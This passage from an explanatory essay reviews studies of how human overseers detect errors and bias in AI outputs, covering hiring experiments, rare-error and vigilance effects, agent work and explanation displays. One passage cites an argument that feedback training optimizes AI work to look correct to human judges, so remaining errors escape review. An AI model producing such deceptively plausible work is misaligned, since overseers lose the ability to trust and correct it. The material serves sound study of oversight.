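Two of the five candidates in each round were White, two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favor one group by two to one. The first round had no AI recommendations. In the next three, the recommendations were balanced, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés. In the severe condition, the system recommended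 both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, the results were:

| Recommendations | Rounds in which the AI system favored White candidates | Rounds in which participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | – | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
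| Moderately biased toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased toward the other group | 0% | 9% |

With a moderate bias, people's choices matched the system's almost exactly. They resisted a severe bias only slightly. The results for low-status jobs were similar. Participants favored White candidates in 85% of rounds when the system was severely biased toward them and in 14% when it was severely biased against them.

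Wilson and colleagues found that neither experience of hiring nor knowing about the use of AI in hiring made people less likely to follow along. Some participants took an implicit association test before they saw the résumés. This sorting task, which many employers use in bias training, is meant to reveal unconscious associations, here between race and status. Taking it first seemed to make people's choices up to 13% less stereotypical. But the evidence is weak, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant and people's test scores didn't predict their choices.

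People's opinion of the recommendations mattered more, but participants who called them poor were still strongly influenced by some of them. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, a severe bias that matched common racial stereotypes changed choices by only 4 percentage points on average, while an equally severe bias that went against them changed choices by 49 points. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it fits the placement study well. In both experiments, people seem to have been better at noticing a bias they already knew about.

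Participants in the Washington experiment might well have relied less on the AI's recommendations if they had noticed the bias. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on an AI system's recommendations when they noticed that these were biased. But the Washington participants had little chance to notice. A fair system that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose both from the same group a third of the time, so seeing two White names recommended was only weak evidence of bias, and each participant saw just one round of this kind.

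Following the recommendation was also a sensible way to break a tie. The qualified candidates were equally good, so no single choice among them was wrong, and the system never recommended the unqualified one. The 90% figure therefore shows how easily a biased system can decide between equal candidates. People might follow it less often if it favored someone clearly worse.

### When overseers know that the system discriminates

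A study by the European Commission's research center, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to real oversight because it tested professionals. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

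About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI system, which used gender and nationality in its predictions, favoring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" system that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told people which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how many plus or minus signs each applicant got for being a man or a woman.

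The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

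The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favored women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system it turned into a preference for men. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals' own preferences, which they had stated beforehand, affected their decisions about as much with either system as without AI. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. The fair system didn't remove this bias, because its users could override the advice in favor of applicants they preferred.

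Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), concludes that overseers often go along with an AI system's biases when these fit the organization's norms and objectives. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common this is. The experiment's payment scheme could also have led participants to go along with the biases, since it paid them for picking productive or reliable applicants but not for fairness. The generic system was also the more accurate of the two (91% against 85% for hiring), so participants had a financial reason to prefer it.

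The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) presented the study as a sign that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is a reasonable conclusion, but the study is not evidence that professionals are bad at detecting discrimination, since the researchers had already told them about it.

### Why people agree with an unfair system

Only the pay-decision studies can distinguish poor sensitivity from a high threshold for flagging, because participants saw both just and unjust decisions and had to flag the unjust ones. The Washington and Commission experiments measured how closely people's choices matched the AI system's recommendations. An overseer may agree with an unfair recommendation for several reasons, and the plausible reasons differ between these two experiments.

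| Reason for following an unfair recommendation | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't notice the bias | Plausible, since nobody mentioned it and each round gave little evidence | Unlikely, since the instructions described it |
| She suspects bias but wants more evidence | Plausible | Unlikely |
| She has the same prejudice | Can't explain most of the effect, since people followed biases in both directions | Part of the explanation, since people's own preferences affected their choices |
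| She puts her employer first | Unlikely, since she had no real employer | Plausible, given the interviews and the payment scheme |
| She needs a way to choose between equals | Very plausible | Less plausible, since most applicants differed in several ways |

Suppose the delivery company finds that its manager approves 95% of the scores that penalize parental leave. The company can't tell from that rate why she approves them. If she doesn't notice the penalty, she needs better evidence, such as a comparison with an otherwise identical applicant who took no leave. If she has noticed it but thinks people who take leave are less committed, the comparison will only confirm that the system scores applicants as she would. And if she believes her boss wants leave penalized, the company has to change what it asks of her.

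People can also disagree with a biased system for bad reasons. If a German manager overrides a fair recommendation because he wants to hire a German, the agreement rate falls, and a company that treats overrides as a sign of vigilance would mistake his bias for vigilance.

### Explanations and unfair recommendations

Explaining how the system reached its recommendation might help overseers. If the manager could see that parental leave lowered the score, she would know what to object to. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) tested this idea in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, using explanations that highlighted the features that influenced the recommendation. Some explanations highlighted features related to gender, and others highlighted features that looked relevant to the task.

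People did respond to signs of gender bias. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender, according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas. But these overrides were no more accurate than the others. Schoeffer and colleagues reported in a 2023 version of the paper that the explanations didn't enable people to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. In signal detection terms, the explanations seem to have changed people's threshold for overriding without improving their sensitivity, much like the warning banner on the manager's screen.

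Explanations that looked relevant to the task had a worse effect, because people then relied on the system in a way that reinforced errors in line with stereotypes. For example, the software might wrongly rate a woman as better suited to reception than to dispatching and highlight her "customer service experience". The manager may find that reasonable and accept the rating. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are not a reliable way to make outcomes fairer.

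One reason may be that a feature can influence a recommendation unfairly without looking unfair. Systems that never use demographic data can still discriminate through proxies, which are features that correlate with group membership. If an explanation lists "eight-month gap in employment" but not gender, a manager has to make the connection herself.

A newer approach is to tell people directly how biased the system is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 members of the US public to grant or deny parole on the basis of criminal records. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how much the system's performance differed between Black and White people, and which features contributed to the difference. A participant's accuracy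 differed between the two groups by an average of 27 percentage points when deciding alone, 17 with a recommendation, and 11 with both a recommendation and the chart.

Chance alone could produce this whole improvement, because participants made only 8 decisions alone, but 16 with a recommendation and 32 with the chart. The researchers counted a gap in accuracy between the ethnic groups, in either direction, as bias, and a large gap easily arises by chance when there are few decisions. Someone with no ethnic bias who is right 60% of the time, about the average in this study, would show an average gap of 27 points with four decisions per group, about 19 with eight and about 14 with sixteen. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect of the different numbers of decisions, but this is hard to reconcile with the calculation.

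Other results from the same study are less affected by this problem. People agreed with the AI system 57% of the time with the chart and 59% without it, which is not a significant difference. They also found the tool harder to use with the chart. When asked how large the displayed bias was and which group it harmed, participants answered correctly only 65% and 60% of the time, respectively, even though the chart showed both. And because the charts came from a random number generator, even someone who read them perfectly could not have used them to tell which recommendations were wrong.

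A better test would vary the explanations, include both fair and unfair recommendations, and ask people which are unfair. Gao, Xu and Liu (2025) propose a similar experiment in *How Input Explanation and Bias Forewarning Shape Users' Overreliance on AI Hiring*. They plan to compare rich and sparse explanations, with and without an advance warning about bias, and to use signal detection theory to study how well people detect bias in an AI hiring system. The paper has no results yet.

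## How the checking task affects detection

Unlike the participants in the pay studies, an overseer may be working late in the afternoon, with only a minute to check each output and only one error in every hundred outputs. Researchers have studied these conditions mainly with inaccurate outputs or with targets such as weapons in luggage, so applying the results to unfair outputs is an inference.

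### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the cases contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The effect also occurs with road hazards, baggage scans and mammograms, and according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, it affects trained radiologists and security officers too.

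When targets are rare, people mainly raise their threshold for reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task in which 40–60% of cases contained a target with one in which 1–30% did. People's thresholds were about 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, a very large difference. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other cases, differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could be due to chance.

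Peh and colleagues' formula implies a higher threshold for rarer errors, so an overseer who raises her threshold in this way isn't necessarily failing.

The true shift may be smaller than 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that journals favored striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. But the direction was very consistent, and neither the observers' expertise nor time limits significantly affected it.

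People's threshold for reporting a target rose more when they learned after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, they learn in nearly every case that there was nothing to find. Most overseers get far less feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate how much their thresholds rise.

Without feedback, the threshold can move the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorting items into categories put more borderline cases in a category as it became rarer. A manager looking for unfair scores might similarly start to flag milder cases as flagrant ones disappear, because unfairness comes in degrees and nobody tells her which scores were unfair. This is a guess, since those experiments didn't involve AI outputs.

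### When the system gets better

A more reliable system makes errors rarer, and the errors that remain may also be harder to see. Suppose the delivery company's software makes 50 errors in 1,000 scores. Forty are obvious, and the manager catches 90% of those. Ten are subtle, and she catches 20% of those, so she catches 38 errors in all, or 76%. The developer then fixes 36 of the obvious errors. Of the 14 that are left she catches about 6, or 40%. If she wrongly flags 5% of sound scores both before and after, her d′ falls from about 2.4 to 1.4, although neither her skill nor her threshold has changed. (Fewer errors get past her in total, about 8 instead of 12.)

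*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) predicts something similar for AI-produced research. Training on human feedback optimizes the work to look correct to human judges, so any errors will be the kind people miss. This is an argument, not an experimental result. It seems more plausible for errors in a written assessment of an applicant than for a misread date, because a developer might train the model on reviewers' approval of its assessments.

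A manager who knows that the system has improved may also spend less time on each score. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose that checking for s minutes catches a share 1 − e^(−αs) of errors, where α measures how quickly checking works. If the error rate is q, a minute costs w and a missed error costs L, the expected cost per output is:

ws + qLe^(−αs)

This is lowest when:

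qe^(−αs) = w / (αL)

The left side is the share of all outputs that are undetected errors. The right side doesn't contain q, so a sensible overseer lets through the same number of errors however many the system makes. Once the system's error rate q falls to that level, she should stop checking. The table assumes that w / (αL) is 1% and that one minute of checking catches 39% of errors (α = 0.5).

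| Errors per 1,000 outputs | Best checking time per output | Share of errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.2 minutes | 88% | 10 |
| 40 | 2.8 minutes | 75% | 10 |
| 20 | 1.4 minutes | 50% | 10 |
| 10 | None | 0% | 10 |

The share of errors she catches falls from 88% to nothing, even though she is never careless. This becomes dangerous if she misjudges the error rate. If she thinks the system makes 20 errors and it makes 80, she checks for 1.4 minutes and lets 40 through instead of 10. A run of good outputs is also weaker evidence of a low error rate than it seems. After 30 careful checks without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. She would need about 300 clean checks to conclude that it is at most 1%.

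In signal detection terms, an overseer who spends less time checking collects less evidence, so her sensitivity should fall. The studies that Caruso and colleagues combined show no such fall on average, perhaps because spotting a weapon in a scan takes seconds while checking a résumé takes minutes. The constant number of errors also depends on the assumed detection curve, and *Counting the Bandages* finds that the number changes with other curves.

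Another problem is that people interfere with correct outputs from highly reliable systems. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey about why highly reliable decision support often leads to poor results. When an AI system is more accurate than a person, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the system alone. The article suggests that people underestimate good systems and feel they ought to contribute something.

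People can miss more errors and still object too much, because the false alarm rate at which they do more harm than good falls quickly as a system improves. Suppose an overseer catches 70% of errors, and each false alarm spoils a sound output. If the system is right 80% of the time, she improves the results as long as she spoils fewer than 17.5% of sound outputs. If it is right 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.7%. An overseer with a 2% false alarm rate would greatly improve the results of the worse system but harm those of the better one, and she could also miss most of the better system's errors.

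*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a signal detection task, with and without a diagnostic aid. Relative to the best possible use, they used the aid less efficiently when it was more reliable and when the task was harder. So people can fail to benefit fully from a good system, as well as miss its mistakes.

They may also be slow to notice when a good system gets worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyzes an experiment with 60 people in which an aid started out 90% or 75% reliable and then lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. When the loss was small, people reported a failure less often if the aid had started at 90%. Yet a small loss would be easier to detect in the better aid by counting errors. Over 100 trials, a drop from 90% to 85% raises the expected number of errors from 10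 to 15, against a normal variation of about 3, while a drop from 75% to 70% raises it from 25 to 30, against a variation of about 4. This suggests that people wanted more evidence before doubting the better aid.

### Long watches

Since the 1940s, laboratory studies have found that people who watch for rare signals detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, often within the first half hour. Psychologists call this the *vigilance decrement*. It can happen because people stop noticing the signals or because they need stronger evidence before they report one.

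Suppose the hiring manager flags 80% of errors and 5% of sound scores in the morning, for a d′ of about 2.5, but only 60% of errors in the afternoon. If her false alarm rate has fallen to 1.3%, her d′ is unchanged and she has become more reluctant to object. If it is still 5%, her d′ has fallen to 1.9 and she has become worse at telling errors from sound scores. Reminding her of the consequences of missing an error might be enough in the first case, while a break might help in the second.

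Caruso and colleagues cite early vigilance experiments in which the frequency of signals affected only the threshold. These results help explain why people miss rare signals during a watch, but not why they miss more of them toward the end.

It is also unclear how well the classic results apply to people who check AI outputs. In many vigilance experiments, the signal is brief and disappears if the person looks away. A résumé stays on the screen until the manager has finished with it, so she can pause, go back or look something up. Each applicant is also a little different from the last.

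Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They say that users who have to approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to each one. Many people describe their own work this way, but this is a position paper that relies on such accounts and on research about other automated systems. It therefore can't show whether tired overseers become less able to tell bad outputs from good ones or need stronger evidence before they flag a problem.

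At least one recent experiment found that people improved during a session. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to check AI-generated code in two rounds of three tasks. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although their physiological arousal gradually declined. They saw their results between rounds, so what they learned may have outweighed any fatigue. Each task also took minutes, so the session was much shorter than a working day.

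### Time pressure

Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer in a hurry may not look long enough to notice a cue. She may also rely more on the AI to save effort. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied time pressure with 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumor cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each session had a time limit.

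The AI system improved participants' estimates overall and reduced the harm that time pressure had done when they worked alone. But participants also abandoned correct judgments after seeing wrong estimates from the system, at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%. This study had no group that judged the images twice without AI, so some of the changes may have been ordinary inconsistency.

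Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. This is easier to understand with a measure that researchers call the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If a pathologist correctly estimates 30% and the AI system estimates 60%, a weight of 0.5 gives a final estimate of 45%, which is 15 points too high, and a weight of 0.7 gives 51%, which is 21 points too high. She abandons a correct judgment in both cases, but the second error is larger. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the participant's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure.

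If the advice comes from a separate source that is about as good as the pathologist, averaging the two is sensible. Giving the advice half the weight is therefore not a bias in itself. Giving wrong advice as much weight as right advice would show poor detection. An expert who moves halfway toward every AI estimate cannot tell the good ones from the bad, even if the average weight looks reasonable.

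We can't tell from the experiment whether time pressure reduces sensitivity or raises the threshold for rejecting advice. We also can't tell whether time pressure always makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people under time pressure relied on automation more, and another in which they relied on it less.

### Difficult cases and small errors

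The size of an error has a clearer effect. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted wrong ratings among an AI system's correct ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each one. Experts detected 29% of the planted errors that were 2 points off, 41% of those 3 points off and 55% of those 4 points off.

The differences between these detection rates appear to reflect sensitivity. The experts judged all the errors alongside the same correct ratings and didn't know in advance how large an error would be, so they couldn't have used a different threshold for each size. The false alarm rate is therefore the same for all three sizes and cancels out when we compare them. The difference in d′ between the largest and smallest errors is z(0.55) − z(0.29), or about 0.7.

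Noticing the AI system's errors had little effect on whether the experts revised their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right. A company that looked only at revisions would conclude that the experts had hardly noticed the errors.

However, a large error is not always easy to see. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* reports an experiment in which people judged whether patients were heading for a medical emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50–60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, even though the screen showed data that didn't support the prediction. The study measured decisions, so it doesn't show whether people overlooked the contradiction or noticed it and trusted the prediction anyway.

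People also have trouble when a case is hard for the AI system. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the kind that a company might send to a human reviewer. The model was wrong on 76 of them. Showing people its top two answers made them much more accurate when it was right but didn't help meaningfully when it was wrong, and people who saw its answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not. Reviewers probably have little evidence of their own on hard questions, which would mean low sensitivity. But a high threshold for disagreeing could also explain the result, because there is no measure of how readily people rejected right answers.

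In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people distrust an AI system more after seeing it fail at an easy task than at a hard one. In the study, 577 US adults watched a tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded.

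The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams led to an average bid of $0.23 and errors on hard ones to $0.25, which was not a significant difference. The response to the number of errors was also modest. The success rate fell from 90% to 50%, which would be worth 20 cents if participants expected the same rate for themselves, yet bids fell by only 6 cents. (They had to write their own prompts, so they may have expected a different rate.)

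The tool's errors were easy to see, so this experiment concerns reliance rather than detection. It is still relevant to the threshold, because an overseer's estimate of how often a system fails should affect how readily she objects. If the delivery company's software misreads a clear date, the manager may not become much more suspicious of its judgments about complicated careers.

### Work done by AI agents

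In the cases so far, the overseer has judged one output at a time. An AI agent carries out many steps itself, then gives her a finished piece of work and perhaps a long record of those steps. Dissanayake and colleagues studied 36 people who each used a coding agent to write six short programs. Two programs were correct, two had a defect that made the supplied tests fail, and two had a hidden defect but passed the tests. The instructions stated that the tests covered only basic functionality.

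Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each check got:

| Stage | Number of the 71 tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that was relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test.)

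One program had to calculate a customer's balance from charges, refunds and cancellations, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Participants could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal it, and people who carefully tested cancelled charges worked just as hard but came no closer to finding it.

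The main difficulty was producing the right evidence. People produced it in 35 of 71 tasks (49%), and when they did, they recognized the defect 86% of the time. They therefore recognized the defect from the evidence in 42% of all tasks. Perfect interpretation would have raised this only to 49%, while producing the evidence in every task and interpreting it as well as before would have raised it to 86%.

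Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence at 4.30 when they had fixed the defect in the first round and 4.12 when they had not. In the second round, the ratings were 4.22 and 3.94. Yet the share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% for one program to 75% for another. Time was a better indicator of success than confidence. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. But some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defects they had found, so requiring everyone to spend 11 minutes may not improve detection as much as this difference suggests.

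Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people wrongly objected to correct programs, so readers can't calculate sensitivity (d′) or response bias (c). Participants' lack of evidence suggests low sensitivity, but a participant who was readier to suspect the agent might also have run more revealing tests.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist who worked with a lead agent and several specialist agents for more than 50 hours across three experiments at an X-ray facility. The agents controlled the instrument, analyzed the data and chose where to measure next. An AI system later searched the messages for every error that someone had caught.

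| First to catch the error | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 17 (20%) | 14 (9%) | 26 (18%) |
| The lead agent | 41 (47%) | 66 (41%) | 69 (48%) |
| A specialist agent | 29 (33%) | 82 (51%) | 48 (34%) |
| Total | 87 | 162 | 143 |

The scientist caught some errors that the agents had trouble seeing. In the third experiment, the lead agent confirmed that the minimum distance between measurements was set to 0.01 mm. The scientist looked at a map of the results and noticed that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was right but had no effect. A specialist agent then corrected the program. Finding this error required comparing the setting with what the instrument did.

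The scientist's percentages aren't hit rates, because they leave out errors that nobody caught and don't count errors that the scientist would have caught if an agent had not caught them first. The 9% in the second experiment may reflect the agents more than the scientist, since the specialists corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their own programs. The study also involved only one scientist at one facility. A human annotator who checked 21 of the correction histories agreed with 18, so the counts are approximate.

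### Why a yes-or-no model fits agent work badly

The signal detection model applies to a list of items, each either sound or an error, but an agent's work doesn't come with such a list. Suppose the delivery company's agent takes 200 steps to process a batch of applications, and each step independently has a 1% chance of an error. Errors are rare if we count steps, but the chance of at least one in the whole batch is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. A manager who flags every batch will be right about 87% of the time, but her flags won't show where the errors are. If she has to approve every step instead, she will be looking for errors that occur in only 1% of the items she checks.

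The steps also depend on one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can store a wrong result and reuse it, and how one error can lead to several others. If the agent misreads a date format at step 12 and then miscalculates 40 scores, the manager could face one error or 41, depending on how we count. She can correct all 40 scores if she flags one and traces the cause. If she instead catches 39 one by one and never finds the cause, her hit rate will be high, but the next batch will be wrong too. Catching the error at step 13 also prevents much more harm than catching it at step 190, after the rejections have gone out, but both count the same in a hit rate.

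A company also can't tell how much human checking an agent needs just by knowing how accurate it is. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

The most serious difficulty is that the overseer chooses what evidence to collect. In the basic model, she receives evidence and then decides whether it is strong enough to indicate an error, so her sensitivity and her threshold are separate. When she oversees an agent, a slight suspicion may lead her to run a test that proves the error, which she would not otherwise have run. Even if every step is clearly displayed, she must still decide which ones to examine. Being more willing to doubt can therefore make her better at telling good work from bad. The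 warning banner on the hiring manager's screen could not do this if it only lowered the manager's threshold.

The coding experiment provides weak evidence of this. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a program that had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when they had a correct program in between. Their checks were also more often generic after the correct program. The failure seems to have made people suspicious enough to run better tests, and a single success seems to have reassured them. But the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people, so the effect needs to be tested in a larger experiment, preferably one that also counts how often suspicious people object to correct code.

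## How the system presents its output

Programmers who had just watched a program fail seemed to test the next one more carefully. What an overseer sees on her screen can also affect how carefully she checks and how readily she objects. The display can give her new evidence, as the extracted facts would, or only change how much evidence she needs before she objects, as the warning banner might.

### Recommendations and the threshold

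Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment shows most clearly that an interface can change the threshold. AI recommendations lowered people's threshold for reporting a theme by 0.19 to 0.34 but had no significant effect on sensitivity or accuracy.

The puzzles contained words that seemed to belong to a theme but didn't. Participants solved ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. Sensitivity improved from the first ten to the second in every group, and most in the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation. Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation discourages the mental effort that makes people better at a task.

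They call the lower threshold a "hidden bias", but it isn't necessarily worse. The baseline c in their statistical model was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to report a theme, and the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether that is good depends on how common themes are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The result is hard to apply to oversight because the signal in this experiment was a theme, not an AI error. Suppose the delivery company's software labels each applicant qualified or unqualified, and the hiring manager has a d′ of 1.5 for telling qualified applicants from unqualified ones. Suppose also that the interface lowers her threshold for calling someone qualified from 0.5 to 0.16, a change as large as the biggest shift in the experiment.

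| The software's error | Share she catches before | Share she catches after |
|---|---|---|
| It calls an unqualified applicant qualified | 89% | 82% |
| It calls a qualified applicant unqualified | 60% | 72% |

She now misses more undeserved invitations but catches more undeserved rejections, so the effect on her total depends on which errors the software makes. (This assumes that she judges each applicant independently of the software's verdict. If the verdict pulls her toward agreement, she will catch fewer errors of both kinds.)

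The experiment therefore doesn't show that recommendations make people worse at catching AI errors, but its groups of about 58 people were too small to rule out a modest effect on sensitivity.

A company could try to protect the manager's threshold by hiding the recommendation until she has made her own judgment. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed evidence on this. In one experiment, physicians made more accurate diagnoses when they saw the AI's advice after making their own first diagnosis. In another, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, and those who saw it afterwards rarely changed their minds.

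### Checking extracted information against its source

One of the delivery company's ideas was to show the facts that the software had extracted from each résumé. Braun, Greve and colleagues tested something similar in *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue* (2022). They asked 187 people, mostly students, to play recruiters and check the details that an AI system had extracted from five résumés. For about half of them, the screen highlighted the passage each detail came from, drew a line between the two, and showed the AI system's confidence level.

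People who saw the colors, lines and certainty ratings found 93% of the errors, and the others found 88%. Showing the details in batches of four to six made no significant difference overall, but it seemed to help when errors were rare. When there were only five errors, people found 91% of them with batches and 84% without.

These results are encouraging, but the certainty ratings made the task unrealistically easy. The system showed low certainty only for details that were wrong, so participants could have found errors from the ratings alone. That would work less well with real software, which sometimes shows high certainty for wrong details.

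Braun and colleagues also measured only hits, which rose from 88% to 93%. If false alarms had also risen, from 2% to 4%, d′ would have stayed the same. Each participant checked 50 details, 30 or 45 of them correct, so this would take less than one extra false alarm per person. The colors probably did help people find the right passage, but the hit rates alone don't prove it.

The two later experiments in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* come from the same research group, and one of them also found that screen design matters. The evidence for the importance of layout therefore comes from more than one experiment, but largely from one group.

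How an overseer records an objection is also part of the interface. *Bias in the Loop*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, describes an annotation experiment with 2,784 people. The extra effort of entering the right figure, as well as flagging the wrong one, led people to accept more mistakes.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

An explanation can describe the software's reasoning accurately and still be of little use to an overseer. Suppose the software rejects an applicant and reports that experience counted for 60% of the decision, the license for 25% and location for 15%. The manager now knows what mattered to the result, but she can't check any faster whether the software read the dates correctly. If the software instead reports "experience: 1 year" and highlights the line it got this from, she can check it in seconds.

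*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In its main example, an AI system says that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the system. If the system draws the path, she can follow it to check whether it crosses a wall. The paper compares this to computational problems in which finding a solution may take exponential time but checking one is fast.

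They then sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation made verification possible:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Person and AI together beat either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3 |

In the three exceptions, people and the AI together also did better than either alone when the AI gave recommendations with confidence scores but no explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. The five successes also came from mazes and question-answering tasks, where answers are much easier to check than a prediction about who will make a good dispatcher.

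Even a verifiable explanation has to save time. Suppose the manager needs six minutes to judge an application from scratch, or ten hours for 100 applicants. If the explanations let her check each score in one minute, and she then redoes the five that fail, she needs 130 minutes. If each explanation takes five minutes to check, she needs almost nine hours and has little reason to use them.

People seem to take the effort of checking into account. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI system. The difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people accepted the system's wrong answers. The paper concludes that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. This could also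 explain why *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) had to abandon its assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail.

Highlighting helps less when the system has overlooked something. If the path it draws through a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but there may still be another way out. If it reports that there is no way out, it has no path to draw. Similarly, if the software reports that an applicant has no dispatcher's license, it has no line to highlight, and the manager has to read the whole résumé to be sure. Fairness may be even harder to verify this way, since no single line shows that a score was fair.

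### Confidence displays

Many systems also show how certain their outputs are, which in principle helps an overseer decide where to look. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 pharmacists who compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference pictures. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI system that recommended accepting or rejecting the bottle. Half of the pharmacists also saw a histogram of 50 predictions the system had made from the same photograph. Closer agreement among the predictions meant greater certainty.

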